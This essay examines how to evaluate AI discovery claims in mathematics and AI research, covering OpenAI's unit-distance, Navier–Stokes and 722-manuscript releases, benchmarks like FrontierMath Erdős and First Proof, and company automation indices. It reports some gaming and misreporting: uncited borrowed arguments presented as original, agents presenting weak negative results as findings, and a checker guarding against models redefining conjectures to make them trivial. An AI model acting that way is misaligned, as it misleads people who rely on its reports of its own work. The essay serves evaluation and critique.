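Announcements of AI discoveries often combine several claims that each need separate evidence. Suppose a company says its model has discovered that a cheap food dye kills a crop fungus. This claim could fall short in five ways.

| Condition | How the claim about the dye could fail |
|---|---|
| It is new | A seed company has known about the effect for years and kept it secret |
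| It is correct | The effect disappears when another laboratory repeats the experiment |
| It is significant | The fungus damages hardly any crops |
| The AI obtained it | A user suggested the dye, and the model only planned the experiment |
| It doesn't restate published work | A paper from the 1970s reports the effect under the dye's old chemical name |

The next table applies these conditions to six claims from mathematics, using what was publicly known by late November 2026.

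| Claim | New | Correct | Significant | Obtained by the AI | Not a restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems (October 2025) | no | yes | somewhat | only the search | no |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method (2025) | yes | yes | somewhat | yes, with a human-written scorer | yes |
| Unit-distance conjecture (May 2026) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ten results from Astra (August 2026) | yes | very probably | yes | yes, by OpenAI's account | two reuse published ideas |
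| Navier–Stokes (September 2026) | probably | very probably | yes | disputed | unclear |
| 722 manuscripts (October 2026) | mostly unchecked | partly checked | varies widely | not independently confirmed | mostly unchecked |

### Two claims from 2025

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems when he died in 1996. In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them and made progress on eleven more. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The researchers admitted their mistake and deleted most of their posts.

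Finding those papers was useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao considers literature searches the most immediate benefit of AI to his field. But the episode weakens the argument from memorisation, because the answers were already in print even though the leading list of these problems marked them as open. According to The Decoder, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI later said that the company's models had since produced more than ten new solutions worth publishing in journals.

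AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for new results by evolving computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, another program scores each version, and the best versions are changed further. Hassabis described it to CMSWire as a way to "discover new knowledge". In 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual comparison was 49, the number needed when a method from 1969 is applied twice.

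Whether this was new depends on the exact claim. Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that also takes 48 multiplications, but it works only if a × b always equals b × a. That is true of ordinary numbers but not of grids of numbers, so Winograd's method, unlike AlphaEvolve's, can't multiply a large grid by treating it as a grid of smaller ones. DeepMind also reported that, on a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. The system needs a program that can score every attempt, so it can't be used in most of science.

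### The unit-distance conjecture and ten more results

The best-supported case of a new discovery by AI is from May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He conjectured that if we put many points on a sheet of paper, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one centimetre apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that some arrangements have substantially more pairs.

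Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist, called the result a milestone for AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Litt's colleague Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers by other researchers that drew on the work, including one that disproves another well-known conjecture. Those papers are better evidence of significance than early praise, because the researchers spent their own time on the ideas. The result also partly meets Wolf's standard because, although Erdős asked the question, the model showed that the answer he expected was wrong.

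In August, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. It said the model had generated the mathematical arguments and turned them into computer-checkable proofs, while people had helped prepare the manuscripts. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at an existing model's prices. OpenAI initially said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade.

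Specialists soon disputed that, as Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports. One result improves the limit on how tightly spheres can fit together in spaces with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said its proof depends on an argument that the manuscript presented as original but that came from a 2016 paper he co-wrote. Another result shows that at least one group, a structure mathematicians use to describe symmetry, can't be approximated in a particular way by simpler groups. Its key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

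OpenAI corrected its statement about the lack of progress and said that it meets the standards expected of human mathematicians. Both theorems were new, even though important parts of their proofs weren't. Human mathematicians also build on published ideas, but they are expected to cite them. Without the citations, a reader would give the model credit for more than it did.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them every day. Mathematicians didn't know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach a point where the equations break down. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found an example of such a breakdown.

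NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that around 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of $6 million to $10 million. They produced a 166-page manuscript and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The check succeeded, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said mathematicians seem to agree that the proof is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, says the problem has "apparently" been solved, and its rules require a long review, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

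It is less clear how much help the AI had. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were close to their own solution and were using AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI says it began its effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Even a rumour helps, because it suggests that spending millions of dollars on such problems might pay off. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI, or perhaps its agents, also knew about his approach. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs, and outsiders can't settle the matter without records that only OpenAI has. The same problem can arise whenever scientists share unpublished work with a chatbot, because a search of the literature wouldn't show what users had told the model.

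### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most ambitious claims. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on the line where a coordinate called the real part equals 1/2. The manuscript claims that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. This is much weaker than the hypothesis, but it would be a remarkable advance because mathematicians had never ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width next to the line where the real part equals 1.

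A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error.

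Three withdrawals out of 722 is under half a percent, but that counts only the errors found so far. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified, because OpenAI hasn't released the prompts or the model. A prompt can give the model a lot of help. For example, adding "by adapting the method of the following paper" to "prove this conjecture" may give it the main idea.

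### Successes without the number of attempts

A list of successes doesn't show how often a model succeeds. If two models each solve ten open problems, but one tried 20 and the other 5,000, a scientist with one particular problem would much prefer the first. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the number of problems tried a "denominator". When OpenAI published ten solutions in August, Willison (2026) noticed that the company hadn't said how many problems it had tried.

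The number of attempts also affects how much we should trust the successes. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, and 2% of its failures are convincing enough to pass an initial check. If it solves 10% of the problems, it produces 400 correct proofs and 72 wrong ones that pass, so about 15% of the announced results are wrong. If it solves only 1%, it produces 40 correct proofs and about 79 wrong ones that pass, so about two-thirds of the announced results are wrong.

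OpenAI disclosed more in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 families answers one of them, the model got a publishable result on about 9%. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too. Without them, we can't tell whether the model failed on the hardest 91% or on a random mixture.

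Several mathematicians also suspect that the model wrote some of the problems itself, because they are so specialised or go against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the 9% depends heavily on which questions the model chose, and a model that picked easier ones would score higher. But the model would also have begun to do what Wolf thought was missing.

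### How long checking takes

A measure that takes years to give a result would have the same fault as economic growth. The Clay Institute will probably take a long time to decide on Navier–Stokes, and even the summary of the October release is about 40 pages long. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

Lean makes checking much faster. OpenAI needed only 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about. Someone translating the unit-distance problem into Lean might, for example, forget to require that the points be in different places. A model could then put 50 points in one spot and 50 in another, one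 centimetre away, and get 2,500 pairs from 100 points. Lean would correctly certify that such arrangements break Erdős's limit, but the result would be worthless. Checking a one-page statement for mistakes like this is far less work than reading a 166-page proof, so the objection that checking takes too long is now much weaker in mathematics. Biologists have no equivalent of Lean and still have to repeat experiments.

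### Correct results that few people need

Lean can't show whether a theorem matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field, number theory, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him. One of those seven had a Lean proof. His assessment suggests that counting manuscripts, or even correct proofs, would greatly overstate the number of significant discoveries, though it is only one expert's view of one field.

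A correct answer to an important question can also teach people very little at first. Gómez-Serrano said the Navier–Stokes paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, because it doesn't distinguish its important steps from routine ones. James Maynard of Oxford University, one of 25 Fields medallists who signed a statement criticising AI companies' conduct, said the aim had been to understand the problem as well as answer it. Understanding also matters for practical reasons. Buckmaster hopes that insight into these equations will lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft wings, and engineers can't get such models just from knowing that the equations sometimes break down.

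A discovery that nobody understands is still, for the most part, good evidence of what an AI can do. The agents found a proof that people had sought for decades, even though they explained it poorly. The poor explanations show that the model, at least as OpenAI used it, was much worse at explaining mathematics than at proving theorems, which a count of solved problems would not show.

### Familiar ideas or new ones

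In August 2026, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI wrote that his impression was that mathematicians considered all of AI's insights so far to be of a kind that people "can and do regularly come up with". He wrote this after the unit-distance result and before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

Experts have since disagreed about the quality of the manuscripts. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said that the October release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes solution. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the same manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he read cited other people's work better.

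None of the judgments quoted here describes an idea that a human couldn't have had, so they don't contradict Burnham. But nobody can yet say whether the Navier–Stokes proof contains such an idea, because the people who could recognise one are still trying to understand the manuscript. Martin Hairer of EPFL, a university in Lausanne, said everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem solved, which makes a completely foreign idea seem less likely.

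Requiring a new idea may also be too strict a standard. Litt told Scientific American that "nothing in math is totally without precedent", and most human scientists spend their careers combining known methods. If a mathematician has two publishable ideas a year, 372 families of results would take 186 years, even if every idea in them were ordinary. That volume matters for estimating how much AI will speed up mathematics, but it matters much less for Hassabis and Wolf's question of whether AI can produce a new way of thinking.

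### Rare discoveries and ordinary work

In most fields, AI models make too few discoveries to be ranked by them. If one model makes discoveries at twice the rate of another, we would need about 68 discoveries between them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. There may now be that many in mathematics, if experts can agree on which to count.

The unevenness between fields has causes besides ability. Models improve fastest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. Mathematicians have also adopted AI quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Most of the public evidence also comes from one company, although Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026)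 notes that Anthropic and Google have reported advances too.

A more basic objection is that most valuable work doesn't produce discoveries. A nurse who gives the right dose every day, or an accountant who files correct returns, may never discover anything new to the world. Ability at research also doesn't guarantee ability at such work. A model's ranking can differ even between two technical fields. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's comparison in mathematics but not in software engineering.

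Supporters can reply that they want to measure the most advanced thing AI can do, and that correct tax returns, however many, would not reveal it. For that purpose, one well-documented discovery can be enough. The unit-distance result shows that an AI can make an important contribution to mathematics, and later failures will not change that, but an employer choosing a model for its accounts department would learn almost nothing from the result.

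## Tests that use unsolved problems and real research

A company's list of discoveries usually leaves out the failed attempts, the cost and the human help. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) adds that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already published, and that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. Researchers can address most of these weaknesses by choosing the problems before any model tries them, giving every model the same budget and reporting every result. They also need to use problems with no published solution, to limit the overlap with existing work.

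Unsolved problems have no answer key, so test makers have tried checking answers with specially written programs, human referees and formal proofs.

### Problems that a program can check

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of 50 unsolved problems, each with its own program for testing proposed solutions. One problem concerns the Mathieu group M23, a collection of about 10 million symmetries. The task is to find a polynomial whose roots have exactly those symmetries.

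When AI systems solved their first Erdős problems, it wasn't clear whether those problems mattered or how hard people had tried to solve them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Epoch AI therefore built the set with an editorial board of mathematicians, who helped choose the problems and sort them by significance. Thomas Bloom, a board member, told Epoch AI that tastes differ too much for everyone to approve of the whole list, and that the best they could realistically hope for was problems that interest at least some mathematicians.

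Each model gets four runs per problem, with up to a million output tokens per run. If the verifier accepts an answer, Epoch AI adds it to the headline score only after a mathematician confirms it.

Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these can't go into a test that relies on a program to check answers. Even a problem whose answers can be checked may have no solution. For example, a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and nobody knows whether an odd one exists. A program could easily check a proposed odd perfect number, but if there are none, no answer can pass, and a proof that there are none would score nothing. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of its 50 problems have no solution of the required kind, which would put the highest possible score between 30 and 45.

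Verifiers also make mistakes. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers were too likely to reject a correct solution. Other verifiers accept strong numerical evidence instead of a proof, which is usually safe but can mislead. For example, e^(π√163) is not a whole number, but it differs from one by less than a trillionth.

Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers to pay for more problems, and OpenAI is so far the only buyer. A company with a verifier can test thousands of answers instead of four. Any solution it finds that way is still new mathematics, but the number of solutions isn't comparable with a score from Epoch AI's own runs.

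### First Proof

First Proof tests models on questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research but not published. A model can't look up the answers, and the organisers know that every problem has a solution. Solving one takes much the same work as making a discovery, though it isn't strictly a discovery because the contributor already has a proof.

In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems and gave AI companies and the public a week to solve them. The Harvard Department of Mathematics reports that the AI systems together solved at least six. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed at least five of its proofs were probably correct. But the round had no formal grading, and mathematicians found some of the proofs nearly impossible to check. The introduction to Kolda's *The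 Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes a report that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked, although the rules banned human mathematical help.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) reports on a second round with ten new problems. This time the organisers ran the four AI systems themselves, which gave them more control. The systems produced 39 submissions. Two or three referees from a pool of thirty reviewed each one without knowing which system had written it. The possible grades were essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, requiring major revisions, and rejected (Harvard CMSA, *First Proof, Second Batch*, 2026).

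Together, the four systems got passing grades on seven of the ten problems. The best system got six or seven "basically right", according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, so the other three passed at most one problem that it did not.

Referees can notice things that no program checks. They also judged originality, clarity and citations, so they could have caught the missing credit that specialists later found in OpenAI's August results. But the 39 submissions required 78 to 117 referee reports, and someone has to repeat that work for every new model. Adamczewski and Bloom also suspect the problems may no longer be hard enough for the best systems.

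### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős avoids human grading by accepting only proofs written in Lean. A model can prove or disprove a conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a fair task.

Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in August 2026 from the 652 problems still open on his website. He included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He had criticised people for treating the whole website as a benchmark, because many of its problems are obscure and can be solved with small changes to familiar methods. The selection reflects his own interests as well as Erdős's. Seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets, so one new idea about those sets could conceivably settle several at once.

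The model works on a computer that has no internet access but stores a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It has one attempt at each conjecture, which ends when it produces a verified proof, spends $300 or has worked for 72 hours. A separate checker then examines the proof to make sure the model hasn't altered the conjecture, for example by redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial.

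GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models tested (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) resolved none.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, one of the most famous on the list, but the disproof cost $405 and doesn't count towards the score. The conjecture concerns sets such as {3, 5, 6, 7}, in which every selection of numbers has a different total. In 1931, Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set can be, given the set's size. Repeated doubling gives a set of any size with this property, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, and Erdős conjectured that no set could improve on doubling by more than some fixed factor. Astra showed that large enough sets can beat any fixed factor.

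Astra could spend that much because OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices. Adamczewski and Bloom used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices instead, which turned out to be about half as high, so they later recalculated the costs and counted only solutions under $300. This correction is fair to the other models, but Astra's budget display showed about $140 left when it had actually spent $300, and it might have worked differently with an accurate display.

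Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different setups. Across these attempts and the benchmark run, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
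| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A list of Astra's five successes would leave out the total cost and the failed attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved, compared with roughly $10,000 in the benchmark run, at $300 an attempt. Most of the extra attempts failed. Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the 63 remaining conjectures, trying each one two to five times, and resolved none of them.

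The requirement to use Lean probably lowers the scores. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. With that reservation, Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs on such problems in September as "real but still fairly uncommon".

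### Two solutions against none

Astra's lead is too small to rank it above the other models with any confidence. For example, Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same result on 66 of the 68 conjectures Bloom selected, and only Astra solved the other two. If each model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those two, the same model would solve both half the time. The exact p-value is therefore 0.5, well above the usual limit of 0.05. A lead of five to nothing would give about 0.06, and six to nothing about 0.03. At its success rate, Astra would need roughly 200 conjectures of this difficulty to solve six.

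This calculation treats the conjectures as a sample of similar problems. The evidence that Astra is better is stronger for the two conjectures it resolved. It resolved them again in all eight extra attempts, each time for under $300, so its success probably wasn't just luck. But we can't tell whether it would beat the other models on a different set of problems.

One proof that passes the checker is enough to show, without a significance test, that an AI can solve an important open problem within this budget. Tests of this kind can therefore establish that an ability exists long before they can rank the models that might have it. First Proof has the same limitation because it has only ten problems. If one system solved seven and another solved two of the same seven, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant.

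Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, soon after the launch. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The total combines everyone's solutions, most of which didn't come from runs under Epoch AI's rules, so it isn't a score of 25%.

These solutions still help show how significant OpenAI's release was, because Bloom had picked his 68 conjectures as important beforehand. A list made in advance can therefore help people judge discoveries made outside the test, even when nobody knows what those discoveries cost.

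### AI agents with a research question

In all of these tests, someone else has already stated the problem precisely. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that finding the right question is often harder than solving it, and quote Daniel Litt as saying that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is "often much more difficult than proving them". To test more of a researcher's job, an evaluator has to start with a vaguer question.

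One test is to have AI agents write papers and submit them to a conference, but the results are hard to interpret. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried another method, which they call shadow evaluation. They found two research teams that had written NeurIPS papers but not yet made them public. They gave each team's question to an AI agent and asked members of the team to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One question was about the structure of the personalities that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when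 the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it learned from.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. They could search the web, delegate work to other agents and ask AI tools to review their drafts. Both papers clearly failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the trial, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The research teams said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own and that a few minor results were interesting.

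The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment about what to do next. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both rejected promising ideas after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets, then presented the negative results as findings. One reviewer complained that the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no signal could work. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

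Their own AI reviewer had found many of the same faults, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. This might mean that AI can recognise good research before it can produce it, in which case developers could use an AI reviewer to train better researchers. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

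Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. The collaborators' median estimate had been a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that was right for each paper, both would fail 49% of the time. The records of what the agents did are better evidence, because the agents made the same mistakes in both runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol made them again when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions with different software.

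The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Those two factors could easily explain a narrow rejection, but probably not scores this low, especially since both papers also broke the conference's page limit. The bigger uncertainty is how well newer models would do, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with Opus 5 and Fable 5, among others.

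### An outside list of research tasks

AI companies have much more information than outsiders about how AI performs in research, because their own staff use it every day. For outsiders to understand the companies' figures, they and the companies need a shared list of research tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes one, modelled on a database that economists use to study the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs.

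Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing the results, and communicating them. One group of tasks, for example, covers watching a training run, noticing problems and recovering from them. Each task gets a rating for how far AI has automated it.

| Rating | Role of AI |
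|---|---|
| 0 | not used |
| 1 | occasionally convenient |
| 2 | speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it |
| 3 | does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | does most of the task from a general request, under supervision |
| 5 | does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI admits that its ratings are subjective. The list is also based on how people work now. AI systems might not need to write a memo summarising their findings, for instance, and they might make progress in ways that no current task describes.

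### The companies' own measures

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the first target met on 6 September. It defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate, and OpenAI set the target, defined it and judged the result.

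By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent running for 24 hours counts as three. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI's success rates are more informative. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and success generally became more common between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's categories and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This is consistent with the results of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents were good at engineering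 but bad at deciding what to pursue.

Anthropic uses Epoch AI's ratings in its R&D Automation Index, which it builds from Slack messages and other internal records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that this share is rated level 4. The figure was under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, and none of the measured areas has reached level 5.

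The rise to 26% may make the underlying change look more sudden than it was. Suppose a company has 100 equally large tasks, all at level 3, and a better model raises 26 of them to level 4. The average rating rises only from 3 to 3.26, but the share at level 4 goes from zero to 26%.

That share also doesn't measure the gain in speed. If AI did 26% of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 35% faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic considered its research in August significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. Counting code would suggest a much larger gain, since Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

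Work records should be more reliable than staff impressions. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey about the use of AI models provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. But someone has to rate the records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

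These figures could affect regulation and investment as well as a company's reputation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the time OpenAI published its measures. A company may want a low number if governments base rules on such figures, or a high one if it is seeking investors. An outside task list can't keep these incentives from biasing the figures if only the company can see the records. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own staff. These evaluators could check the ratings against the original records.

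### How these tests could run out

A test made of unsolved problems gets smaller as people and models solve them. Once a proof is public, later models may learn it in training, so Epoch AI plans to compare those models only on conjectures that were still open when their training data ended. As of late October, none of the models it had evaluated had training data later than June, so all 68 conjectures still counted.

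Removing solved problems makes scores from different years hard to compare. Suppose Model A solves 17 of the 68 conjectures, or 25%. A year later, Model B takes the test with those 17 removed and solves 5 of the remaining 51, or about 10%. Model B has the lower score even if it could have solved all 17. Testing both models on the same 51 doesn't fully solve the problem, because that set excludes every conjecture Model A solved, so Model A scores zero. The solved conjectures are still useful, because a later model's failure on one with a published proof is evidence of a weakness.

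Models also tend to solve the easiest problems first. If they kept solving 17 every two months, they would finish the other 51 in six months, but the pace will probably slow because the remaining problems are harder on average. All the models might then score zero on the problems that are left. The test would have stagnated rather than saturated, but it would be no better than a saturated test at distinguishing between models.

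Mathematicians can keep adding open problems, but they need experts like Bloom to decide which ones matter. First Proof has a stricter limit, because its contributors must already have solved every problem. Once models can reliably solve whatever mathematicians can prove and write up for the test, new rounds won't distinguish between the best models.

New research papers will keep providing questions for shadow evaluations, but a pass mark based on conference standards will stop being useful once agents regularly meet it. Anthropic's index is already close to saturating at one threshold, with over 90% of work at level 3 or above. Level 4 could saturate in the same way. If researchers then move to new tasks that aren't on the list, the index could approach 100% while people are still doing essential work.
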